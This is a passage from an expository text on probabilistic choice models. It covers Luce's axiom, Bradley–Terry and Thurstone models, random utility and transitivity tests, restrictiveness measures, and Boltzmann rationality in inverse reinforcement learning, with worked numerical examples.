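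Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, found the connection by dropping positivity. They prove that choice probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if the chooser picks only the menu's best options under some ranking that allows ties, and breaks ties using fixed weights. The options with some chance of being picked then satisfy Arrow's principle. For example, someone might never pick Amsterdam when Cardiff or Bangkok is available, and split their choices between Cardiff and Bangkok two to one.

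Luce wrote in 1977 that the axiom's greatest strength might be as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take their theorem to support him. The support is strongest for someone who always picks the same option from a given menu, because there are then no ties to break and Luce's axiom reduces to Arrow's principle. But if every option has some chance of being picked, every option counts as tied for best, and Arrow's principle rules out nothing. The axiom's only testable claim is then that the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on the menu. It is hard to see why rationality would require this, since a person loses nothing by breaking ties between equally good options differently on different menus. For a noisy chooser, Luce's axiom is an assumption about the noise, and it can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a new option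 closely resembling an old one.

Luce's model also cannot describe some people who never pick one option over another. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito 2017) gives the example of Alice, who usually picks wine over beer but sometimes picks beer, and who sometimes picks soda over beer but never over wine. Positive weights would make her sometimes pick soda over wine, and a zero weight for soda would stop her from ever picking it over beer. Dropping positivity, the requirement that every option is sometimes chosen, does not help either. If wine and beer are each sometimes chosen over the other, and so are beer and soda, the axiom still requires the same of wine and soda. Echenique and Saito therefore remove soda from menus that contain wine, but not from a menu of only beer and soda, and apply the weights to the remaining options.

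In practice, it would be hard to show that Alice *never* picks soda over wine. If she picks wine over beer nine times in ten, and beer over soda nine times in ten, the weights for wine, beer and soda are 81, 9 and 1. The original Luce model then predicts that she will pick soda over wine once in 82 choices. In twenty choices between them, there is a 78 per cent chance that she would never pick soda.

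### Odds that multiply

If a researcher offers only pairs, the choice axiom can't be tested, because a pair contains no smaller menu with a real choice in it. The weights still constrain the choice probabilities. For pairs, the Luce model is called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of picking a over b equal the difference between their scores.

In the example, with Cardiff as a, Bangkok as b and Amsterdam as c, p(a,b) = 2/3, so the odds of a over b are 2, and p(b,c) = 3/4, so the odds of b over c are 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a over c must then be v(a)/v(c) = 2 × 3 = 6, so p(a,c) must be 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If the true figure were 75 per cent, the higher-ranked city would still be chosen more often in every pair, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, but no set of scores would make the model fit all three probabilities.

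Luce's product rule expresses the same restriction without mentioning weights:

p(a,b) × p(b,c) × p(c,a) = p(b,a) × p(c,b) × p(a,c).

Suppose the holidaymaker answers each of the three questions once, independently. The left side is the chance of picking Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff, which is 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/7 = 1/14. The right side is the chance of the opposite circle, which is 1/3 × 1/4 × 6/7, also 1/14. So the model allows circular choices, but a circle in one direction must be as likely as the same circle in the other. Maurice's circle of home, Rome and mountaineering would violate the rule if he made the same three choices every time.

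The cycle sum measures how far choices depart from the rule. It is the log-odds of a over b, plus those of b over c, plus those of c over a, and it is always zero under the Bradley–Terry model.

### How many equations there are to test

With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with one choice frequency. The model has n scores, but one of them can be set to zero because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. That leaves n−1 free scores to fit n(n−1)/2 frequencies, so the frequencies must satisfy

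n(n−1)/2 − (n−1) = (n−1)(n−2)/2

independent equations. There is one equation for three options, three for four options and 36 for ten. To list them, pick a reference option and apply the product rule to it together with each pair of the others. The rule for every other set of three options then follows.

Larger menus add equations. With three options, the full menu adds two independent frequencies but no new scores, so the number of equations rises from one to three.

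Choice frequencies from a single menu can't test Luce's model, however large the menu is and however many people choose from it. The n frequencies add up to 1, so only n−1 can vary independently, and n−1 free scores can match them exactly. Setting u = log p always gives such a match. If three cities attract 50, 30 and 20 per cent of travellers, weights of 50, 30 and 20 reproduce those shares. This is a simple case of Berry's result about single menus.

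### Which menus make a test possible

Most experiments offer more than one menu but not every possible pair. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) shows what the Luce model implies for any set of menus. In its main example, the researcher has choice frequencies for {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. The researcher can't check the choice axiom, because none of these menus contains another, or the product rule, because no three of the pairs form a circle.

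Under Luce's choice axiom, if people pick a over d more often than they pick b over d, they must also pick a more often than b from {a, b, c}. The choice frequencies in the pairs {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d} determine the shares from {a, b, c}. If the odds of choosing a, b and c over d are 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, those shares must be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The four menus give five independent frequencies, and the model has three free scores, which leaves two equations to test.

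Alós-Ferrer and Mihm generalise the product rule to cover such cases. Their rule applies to any loop of options in which each option shares a menu with the next and the last leads back to the first. The odds of choosing each option over the next, measured on the menu they share, must multiply to 1 around the loop. For example, going from a to b on {a, b, c}, from b to d on {b, d} and from d back to a on {a, d} gives 3/2 × 2 × 1/3 = 1.

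Choice frequencies fit the model if and only if the odds around every loop of options multiply to 1, leaving out options that nobody picks from a given menu. The proof builds a weight for each option by multiplying the odds along a chain from that option to a reference option. Every chain must give the same weight, because if two chains gave different weights, going out along one and back along the other would make a loop whose odds did not multiply to 1.

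An experiment can therefore determine every weight without testing the model. If the researcher offers only {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}, the choices yield a weight for each option and a prediction for every other menu, but these menus form no loop, so the model can fit any frequencies. Such "star" designs, which compare every option with one reference option, are common in economics and psychology. To test the model, the researcher has to add a menu that closes a loop, such as {a, b}. Adding {c, e} would not test it, because e is a new option with its own weight.

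If the only menus are {a, b} and {c, d}, multiplying the weights of a and b by a thousand changes no prediction for either menu, so the researcher can't tell from the choices whether a has a higher weight than c. Adding the menu {b, d} gives the ratio of b's weight to d's. Together with the ratios from the first two menus, this yields a prediction for {a, c}, which the researcher can test by offering that pair.

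### How many choices a test needs

The model's equations apply to exact probabilities, but an experiment gives only estimates. Suppose the holidaymaker faces each pair of cities 100 times and picks Cardiff over Bangkok 67 times, Bangkok over Amsterdam 75 times and Cardiff over Amsterdam 75 times. From the first two counts, the model predicts about 86 for the third. But if the model were true, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. With 1,000 choices per pair and the same percentages, chance would produce such a mismatch less than one time in ten million.

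Luce himself estimated that a reliable test of constant odds would need several thousand observations, according to Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2018), in *On path independent stochastic choice*. He suggested psychophysical experiments as a way of collecting that many. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Average choice*, an earlier version of the same paper, derive the sampling error. If x and y have probabilities p_x and p_y on a menu, and the chooser picks from it n times, the variance of the estimated odds is approximately

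(p_x / p_y²) × (1 + p_x / p_y) / n.

The typical error in the estimated odds, as a proportion of the odds, is the square root of 1/(number of x choices) + 1/(number of y choices). Precision therefore depends mainly on how often the less popular option is chosen. If the odds are 99 to 1, a thousand choices will include about ten of the less popular option, and the estimated odds will typically be off by about 32 per cent.

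The required samples are large even when both options are popular. Suppose the holidaymaker picks Cardiff over Bangkok at odds of 2 to 1, and adding Amsterdam, which gets a tenth of the choices, lowers those odds to 1.6 to 1. A researcher would need about 1,450 choices from each menu to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The total, nearly 3,000, is in line with Luce's estimate.

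Few people will make the same choice a thousand times, so researchers often pool choices from many people. But in pooled choices, the odds between two options can change when a third is added, even if those odds stay constant for each person. For example, adding Amsterdam to a choice between Bangkok and Cardiff might mainly attract people who would otherwise have picked Bangkok, which would raise Cardiff's odds against Bangkok among the rest.

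Ahn and colleagues propose a test that uses averages instead of odds and applies when numbers describe each option, such as the quantity of each food in a meal. Under the Luce model, if two menus have no options in common, the average choice from the combined menu must lie on the straight line between the average choices from each menu. The sampling error of an average has a fixed upper limit, whereas the error in estimated odds can be arbitrarily large. This comparison somewhat overstates the new test's advantage, because when people rarely pick an option, even a large change in its odds hardly moves the average.

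## Thurstone's model, random utility and how much each model rules out

Louis Thurstone's model is older than Luce's and begins with noise in people's judgments rather than a rule about choice frequencies. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone, a psychologist, considered people who compare weights, shades of grey or handwriting samples and don't always give the same answer about the same pair. He proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone inspects it, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression on that occasion.

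In Thurstone's model, the impressions an item makes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The mean is the item's scale value S. The standard deviation σ, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is large for an ambiguous item. If the impressions of items 1 and 2 have correlation r, the difference between them is also normal, and item 1 wins whenever the difference is positive. This gives

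p(1,2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

One can always stretch or squeeze a scale until one item's impressions are normally distributed on it, so Thurstone denied that normality was an assumption about any single item. The empirical claim is that the same scale also makes the other items' impressions normal. Thurstone argued that a flat distribution would fail this test badly, and suggested that researchers also try triangular and other shapes.

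### Five cases and the number of unknowns

The full law has too many unknowns to be useful, because if every pair of items has its own correlation, there are more unknowns than choice frequencies. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case I assumes a single correlation for all pairs. This leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n items, so a researcher needs at least five items, which give ten frequencies for nine unknowns. Case II extends this to groups of judges who each compare every pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Four items then give six frequencies for six unknowns, which is enough to estimate the scale but not to test the model. Case IV approximates Case III when the dispersions are nearly equal.

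Case V, the simplest, assumes that all the dispersions are equal and the correlation is zero. The formula becomes

p(1,2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / (σ√2) ),

and only n − 1 scale values remain to be estimated, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". The assumption of zero correlation matters less than it seems, because any correlation shared by all pairs leads to the same predictions. If a generous mood makes every handwriting sample look better by the same amount, the comparisons come out as before.

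Equal dispersions are a stronger assumption. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers, describes three handwriting samples, A, B and C, each with a dispersion (standard deviation) 1.5 times the previous one's. B lies above A by A's dispersion, and C lies above B by B's dispersion. People would prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B 71 per cent of the time, although the second gap is 1.5 times as wide. Case V would treat the two gaps as equal. Comparing A with C could reveal the mistake, because Case V predicts that people prefer C 86.6 per cent of the time and the true figure is 84.5. Thurstone later proposed a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*.

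### Luce and Case V give almost the same answers

Luce noticed in 1959 that the choice axiom and Case V make nearly identical predictions for pairs, and published a table showing this, as Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. For the holidaymaker who picks Cardiff over Bangkok with probability 2/3 and Bangkok over Amsterdam with probability 3/4, Luce's model predicted 6/7, or 0.857, for Cardiff over Amsterdam. Case V adds the gaps on the normal scale, which are 0.431 for a probability of 2/3 and 0.674 for 3/4. The total is 1.105, so Case V predicts Φ(1.105), or 0.865.

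The two predictions differ by less than one percentage point. Even if the researcher knew the first two probabilities exactly, they would need about 13,700 choices between Cardiff and Amsterdam to have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting Luce's figure at the 5 per cent level when Case V is true. If they had to estimate all three probabilities, they would need about 30,000 choices from each pair.

A third model, Dawkins's threshold model of 1969, is easier to tell apart from Luce's. Each option has a threshold, lower for better options, and a random level of excitation determines which options are acceptable at that moment. The chooser takes the only acceptable option, or picks at random if both are acceptable. The model predicts a probability of 0.833 for the third pair, which about 1,800 choices could distinguish from Luce's 0.857. But Yellott notes that all three models fitted Dawkins's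 extensive pair data very well.

Researchers need far fewer choices to tell Luce's model from Case V when menus are larger. When all three cities are available, Case V with independent noise gives Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam shares of 62.1, 30.4 and 7.5 per cent, while Luce's model gives 60, 30 and 10. About a thousand choices from this menu would be enough to tell whether Amsterdam's share is 10 or 7.5 per cent, again supposing the researcher already knows the probabilities for the pairs. For most purposes that involve only pairs, though, researchers can use whichever model is more convenient.

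### Which noise produces Luce's model

Luce's model is itself an independent-noise model, with fixed scores and a separate draw of noise for each option. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that noise with a Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution produces Luce's model. Under this distribution, the probability that the noise is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)).

An example with alarm clocks shows why it works. Each option a has a clock that goes off at random, at an average rate of v(a) rings an hour, and the chooser takes the option whose clock rings first. At every moment, each clock's chance of ringing is proportional to its rate. So the probability that a's clock rings first is v(a) divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula.

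The same race is also a contest between noisy utilities. The waiting time for option a is Y/v(a), where Y is a random time with an average of one hour and a separate draw for each option. The shortest waiting time has the largest negative logarithm, and

−log( Y/v(a) ) = log v(a) + (−log Y).

So the winner is the option with the highest sum of a fixed score, log v(a), and the noise, −log Y. The noise is at most x exactly when Y is at least e^(−x). For a clock of this kind, this has probability exp(−e^(−x)), so the noise follows the Gumbel distribution.

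Choices from pairs alone cannot show that the noise is Gumbel. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick proved in 1957 that independent, identically distributed noise gives the Bradley–Terry model if and only if the difference between two noise terms follows the logistic curve. Yellott found that some other distributions also have logistic differences, but that only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's model for both pairs and three-option menus. He later constructed two different distributions that give identical choices among three options, which disproved his earlier suspicion that pairs and three-option menus would identify any noise distribution but left the Gumbel result intact. All these results require the noise terms to be independent. Adding the same random amount to every option's utility changes no choices, so correlated noise can produce Luce's model in infinitely many other ways.

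Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from a condition that looks much weaker than Luce's axiom. Suppose someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. With independent, identically distributed noise on every serving, this holds for every k only if the noise is Gumbel. The best of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, moved up by log k, so every drink gains equally. The best of k normal draws varies less as k grows, so the drink with the highest score is chosen more often.

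This derivation is a weaker argument for Luce's model than it first appears, because it requires a person to have separate random reactions to cups that look exactly alike. If the person has the same reaction to every cup of coffee on a given occasion, the condition holds for any noise distribution, and Luce's axiom does not follow.

### Random utility without fixed scores

A general random utility model doesn't require fixed scores or independent noise. On each occasion the chooser has some ranking of all the options and takes the highest-ranked one available. The rankings can have any probabilities, as long as these don't depend on the menu. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, credit Henry Block and Jacob Marschak with showing in 1960 that Luce's model belongs to this family. Thurstone's model also belongs to it.

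As with a single pair, choices from such a model can't show which option has the higher average utility. But choices from several menus can still refute the broader claim that the person maximises something on each occasion.

The simplest such test is regularity, which requires that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Whenever Cardiff is the best of three cities, it is also the better city in any pair that includes it. Cardiff must therefore be chosen from such a pair at least as often as from all three.

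With four or more options there are further restrictions. Suppose the holidaymaker picks Cardiff over Bangkok half the time, and adding either Amsterdam or Dublin alone lowers Cardiff's share to 40 per cent. Adding both could then lower it no further than 30 per cent, because Cardiff loses only the occasions when Amsterdam or Dublin is better than it, and each city accounts for 10 percentage points. A share of 20 per cent would satisfy regularity, but no random utility model could produce it.

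The Block–Marschak conditions extend this reasoning to every menu. For an option a on a menu A, take p(a, A), subtract the probabilities of choosing a when the menu has one extra option, add those for two extra options, and continue alternating until the menu contains everything. The total must not be negative. For the menu {Cardiff, Bangkok} in the example, this is

0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + p(Cardiff, all four) ≥ 0,

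which gives the limit of 30 per cent. The total is in fact the probability of a particular set of rankings, those in which a is better than everything else in A and worse than everything outside it. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that these conditions are also sufficient, so any choice probabilities that meet them come from some random utility model. With only three options, they reduce to regularity.

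### The triangle inequality for pairs

Regularity can't be tested with pairs alone, but random utility still restricts them. On any occasion when the chooser ranks a above c, the third option b must lie below a or above c (or both). So a must be above b, or b above c, and

p(a,c) ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c).

This is the triangle inequality, and it must hold however we label the options. For three options, all the versions together amount to

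0 ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1.

Any three probabilities within these limits can come from some mixture of rankings. The triangle inequalities are also sufficient for four or five options, but six or more options require additional inequalities.

Stochastic transitivity also extends the idea of a consistent ranking to choice frequencies. Suppose a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate at which a beats c to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, strong transitivity holds whenever the choice probability rises with the difference between two fixed scores. Bradley–Terry and Case V both satisfy it because the score gap between a and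 c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c, and so is at least as large as either.

The table applies these conditions to six sets of probabilities, each consisting of p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c).

| p(a,b), p(b,c), p(a,c) | Bradley–Terry | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 3/4, 6/7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 | no | yes | yes | yes |
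| 0.67, 0.75, 0.60 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.55 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | no | no | no | no |
| Share of all triples allowed | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The fourth row comes from a person who is equally likely to have each of the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. This person is transitive on every occasion, yet picks a over b, b over c and c over a two times in three. In the fifth row, the choice frequencies point to a single ranking with a first and c last. But if b beats a and c beats b on only 5 per cent of occasions each, a chooser with a ranking on every occasion can put c above a at most 10 per cent of the time, well below the 45 per cent in the table.

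The right test, weak transitivity or the triangle inequality, therefore depends on why the person's choices vary. If the person has one fixed ranking and sometimes makes errors, at a rate that may differ between pairs but is always below one-half, the choices will satisfy weak transitivity. The fifth row fits this account with error rates of 5, 5 and 45 per cent. If the person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next, the choices will satisfy the triangle inequality. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) favours the second account and recommends abandoning weak transitivity as a model of transitive preferences. It objects that the first account treats anyone who picks each of two options about half the time as extremely error-prone, and cites a study that had to allow error rates above 25 per cent to reconcile its data with fixed transitive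 preferences. But people might well make that many errors when they like two options almost equally, so high error rates alone do not rule out the first account. Choices like those in the last row would count against both accounts.

### What normal noise requires when the variances differ

Thurstone's Case III, with independent normal noise and unequal dispersions, falls between strong and weak transitivity. The option with the higher scale value is always chosen more than half the time, so weak transitivity holds, but strong transitivity can fail. For example, if Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam have scale values of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and dispersions of 1, 0 and 3, the holidaymaker chooses Cardiff over Bangkok 84 per cent of the time and Bangkok over Amsterdam 57 per cent of the time. The holidaymaker chooses Cardiff over Amsterdam only 68 per cent of the time, despite the larger gap in value,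 because their impression of Amsterdam varies so much.

Thurstone's full law, which allows any dispersions and correlations, has too many unknowns to estimate, as Thurstone said, but choices among three items can still refute it. The lead of a over c is the sum of a's lead over b and b's lead over c, while the standard deviation of the difference between a and c is at most the sum of the other two standard deviations. So if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, a's rate against c can't be lower than both of the other rates. This rules out the third row of the table, where a's rate against c is 0.60 and the other two rates are 0.67 and 0.75.

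### What share of possible choices each model allows

The last row of the table comes from treating the three probabilities as coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Each model allows a region of the cube, and the volume of that region is the share of all possible triples the model can fit.

The cube divides into eight equal smaller cubes according to which option in each pair is chosen more than half the time. Six of these correspond to rankings. The other two correspond to cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or the reverse. Weak transitivity rules out only the cycles, so it allows 6/8, or 3/4, of the cube.

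Strong transitivity requires the rate at which the top option beats the bottom one to be the largest of the three rates. This holds in a third of each of the six cubes, so strong transitivity allows 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 of all triples. Thurstone's full law requires only that this rate not be the smallest, which is true in two-thirds of each cube, so the law allows half of all triples.

The triangle inequality cuts off two opposite corners of the large cube. One is the region where p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) is greater than 1, a pyramid with its tip at (1, 1, 0). Three edges of length 1 meet at right angles at the tip, so the pyramid's volume is 1/6. The other corner has the same volume, which leaves 2/3 of the cube for random utility. Most of this region, 5/8 of the cube, also satisfies weak transitivity. The remaining 1/24 consists of cases like the fourth row, where shifting but transitive preferences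 produce a majority circle.

Under Bradley–Terry, the first two probabilities determine the third, so the allowed triples form a curved surface inside the cube and take up none of its volume. Case V also allows only a surface, which lies very close to the Bradley–Terry surface.

These shares fall quickly as the number of options grows. With n options there are n! rankings and 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of pairwise winners. Weak transitivity therefore allows 37.5 per cent of the possible sets of probabilities for four options, 11.7 per cent for five and about one in ten million for ten. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* criticises a common test for not accounting for this decline. Under that test, preferences count as intransitive only if circular patterns appear more often than they would if the person answered at random. With ten options, random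 answers almost always contain a circle, so hardly anyone could fail the test.

### Measuring distance instead of volume

The idea of measuring a theory by the share of possible data it can fit exactly goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1991 proposed subtracting this share from the theory's rate of correct predictions. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that this is a problem for models like Bradley–Terry, because almost any formula with fewer parameters than data points allows only a zero-volume region of the possible data. Selten's measure therefore rates all such formulas as maximally restrictive, even if some come close to fitting everything.

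The measure can also mislead when the volumes are not zero. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang compare two models of a pair of outcomes that each lie between 0 and 1. One model requires the second outcome to be higher than the first. The other divides the possible pairs into a fine chequerboard and allows only those on alternate squares. Each model allows exactly half of the possible pairs, but every pair the chequerboard model excludes is very close to one it allows.

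Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure how far a model is from data generated at random. They define restrictiveness as

r = (average distance from random data to the model's closest prediction) / (average distance from random data to a baseline prediction).

A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1. The requirement that the second outcome be higher scores about 0.30 and the chequerboard about 0.02. Fudenberg and colleagues note that, at the extreme, no data can refute a model that allows every possible distribution of data.

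We can apply the same measure to the cube of triples, using squared distance and a baseline that predicts one-half for every pair. The average squared distance to the baseline is 1/4. A quarter of random triples violate weak transitivity, and the smallest repair moves the frequency closest to one-half just past one-half, an average squared distance of 1/40. Weak transitivity therefore scores (1/4 × 1/40) ÷ 1/4 = 0.025. Random utility scores 0.044 by a similar calculation. Bradley–Terry scores about 0.3, which corresponds to a typical error of 16 percentage points in each frequency.

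On this measure, weak transitivity and random utility rule out very little for three options. Weak transitivity excludes a quarter of all triples and random utility excludes a third, but most of the excluded triples lie close to an allowed one. Bradley–Terry rules out much more, though not nearly as much as the zero volume of the set of triples it allows might suggest. A close fit to three pairs is therefore only modest evidence for Bradley–Terry, and a close fit to the 45 pairs among ten options would be much stronger evidence.

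Restrictiveness also depends on which data count as possible. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) simulated markets in which shoppers choose one of 24 breakfast cereals or buy none. All the simulated shoppers maximised a random utility that fell as the price rose, so the restrictiveness scores measure what a model rules out beyond those assumptions. Multinomial logit, a Luce model whose weights depend on price, sugar content and whether the cereal goes mushy, scored 0.183. Mixed logit, which lets these effects vary between shoppers and so relaxes IIA, scored 0.140. An AI agent that wrote its own prediction program scored 0.026, so a good fit from the agent would be much weaker evidence of any particular pattern in people's choices.

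The extra flexibility of mixed logit brought almost no benefit with real cereal sales. Mixed logit and multinomial logit both achieved about 17 per cent of a flexible machine-learning model's improvement over the baseline. In the simulations, mixed logit fit the choice shares more closely than multinomial logit but was worse at recovering how a change in one product's price affects sales of the others. Its error was 41.6 per cent of the baseline's, compared with 26.7 per cent for multinomial logit.

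All these scores allow the researcher to pick the best-fitting parameters after seeing the data. A person who claims to know the utilities in advance runs a greater risk of being wrong, and Einsiedler proposes measuring this risk by drawing the parameters from the range that earlier studies support. The test case was prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people distort probabilities and value gains and losses differently. For gambles over gains, its formula alone scored only 0.14 for restrictiveness, but the formula with parameters from the literature scored 0.96 on a version of the measure that also counts how narrowly the parameters confine the predictions. With those parameters, the theory kept about two-thirds of its fitted accuracy on gains, but on losses it predicted worse than guessing the midpoint between the two prizes.

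## Boltzmann rationality and the temperature parameter

Boltzmann rationality is the version of the Luce model in which each option's weight is an exponential function of its value. If option a has value u(a), the probability of picking it from menu A is

p(a, A) = exp(β·u(a)) / (sum of exp(β·u(b)) over all options b in A).

The precision β is a positive number that measures how sharply choice follows value. If Cardiff is worth 1 more than Bangkok, the holidaymaker picks Cardiff 52 per cent of the time when β is 0.1, 73 per cent when β is 1 and 99 per cent when β is 5. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the chance of finding a system in a state with a given energy, and temperature corresponds to 1/β. A high temperature therefore means noisy choice. (Machine-learning papers often call β itself the temperature, which reverses the meaning of "high".)

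### From single choices to sequences of decisions

AI researchers mostly apply the model to sequences of decisions, in which each action affects what the agent can do next. They describe the setting with a list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and as 8.1 two steps later.

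The value of an action includes the value of what it leads to. Q*(s,a) is the expected total of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[max Q*(s′,·)],

where s′ is the next state, "max" picks out the value of the best action there, and E averages over the states the action may lead to. For example, an action that pays 2 now and leads to a state whose best action is worth 10 has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q*(s,a)). Ramachandran and Amir used this model in 2007 to infer rewards from behaviour.

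In this model, the agent may make a mistake at every step, but it values each action as if it will never make another. A rival model, maximum causal entropy, takes the agent's future randomness into account. It grew out of work by Ziebart and others in 2008, in which the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, at least when each action has only one possible outcome. Under maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises its expected reward plus α times a bonus for acting randomly. The choice probabilities keep their exponential form, with 1/α in place of β. But the value of the next state is α·log(sum of exp(Q/α) over the actions there), which is higher when several actions are good than when only one is.

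*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference between Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy with a passenger who can take a direct train or a route that is slightly faster unless they miss a connection. Suppose the faster route is worth 2.5 if the passenger catches the connection and 0 otherwise, while the direct train is worth 2 whether they read or sleep on the way. With β and α both 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational passenger compares 2 with 2.5 and takes the direct train 38 per cent of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the direct train is worth log(e² + e²) = 2.69 and the faster route log(e^2.5 + e^0) = 2.58, so the passenger takes the direct train 53 per cent of the time. This is plausible for someone who knows they are careless, but it means that a passenger can choose the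 action with the lower Q* more often.

### Why one environment cannot refute the model

Some Luce model fits any choice frequencies from a single menu. Similarly, some Boltzmann-rational agent fits any behaviour in a single environment, provided the reward can be anything. Suppose an observer knows the environment and γ, and has watched for so long that they know the exact policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Suppose also that all these probabilities are positive. For any β, define

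Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) / β
R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·E[max Q(s′,·)].

The second line is a rearrangement of the Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q must be the optimal value function Q* for the reward R. Since exp(β·Q(s,a)) equals π(a|s), a Boltzmann-rational agent with this reward behaves exactly as the observer saw. Skalse and Abate (2023) give both steps in a footnote in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

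For example, suppose the holidaymaker now lives abroad, in either Cardiff or Bangkok, and decides each year whether to stay or move to the other city. They stay in Cardiff 80 per cent of the time and in Bangkok 50 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the construction gives these figures:

| City and action | Probability | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Cardiff, move | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.99 |
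| Bangkok, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| Bangkok, move | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.49 |

Some reward would have fit any other pair of frequencies equally well. The model does rule out policies that never take some action, but no finite record of choices can show that a probability is exactly zero.

Many other rewards fit equally well. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state leaves the probabilities there unchanged, so the observer can choose one such number freely for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the corresponding result for maximum causal entropy: for any policy with positive probabilities and any choice of values for the states, exactly one reward produces both. As they also explain, with n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent frequencies,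 which leaves n undetermined. The example has four rewards but only two frequencies, so the observer can't tell how much of the appeal of moving to Bangkok comes from the move itself and how much from living there afterwards.

### Restrictions that make a test possible

The model can be made testable by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. Suppose the holidaymaker cares about which city they live in but not about the act of moving. If being in Cardiff is worth D more than being in Bangkok, staying in Cardiff is worth γD more than leaving it, and leaving Bangkok is worth γD more than staying there. Someone who stays in Cardiff 80 per cent of the time must therefore leave Bangkok 80 per cent of the time. The holidaymaker leaves Bangkok only 50 per cent of the time, which refutes the model for every β and γ, although the mistake may be the assumption that they don't care about the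 act of moving.

A researcher can also build the reward from a few features. Suppose the holidaymaker chooses among all ten cities each year, and the reward depends only on the hours of sunshine and the fare. The ten states then give 90 independent frequencies, and the researcher can adjust only two weights, which leaves 88 equations to test.

Another option is to observe the same person in a second environment and require the same reward in both. Suppose the airlines start cancelling half of all flights, so that someone who decides to move has an even chance of spending another year where they are, and suppose the reward for deciding to move doesn't depend on whether the flight leaves. If the holidaymaker still stays at least as often as they move in both cities, the product of the odds of staying in Cardiff and the odds of staying in Bangkok must be the same as before, because one decision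 to move from each city used to lead once to Bangkok and once to Cardiff, and on average it still does. The product was 4 × 1 = 4. If the holidaymaker now stays 80 per cent of the time in both cities, it is 4 × 4 = 16, and no reward fits both records with the same β and γ.

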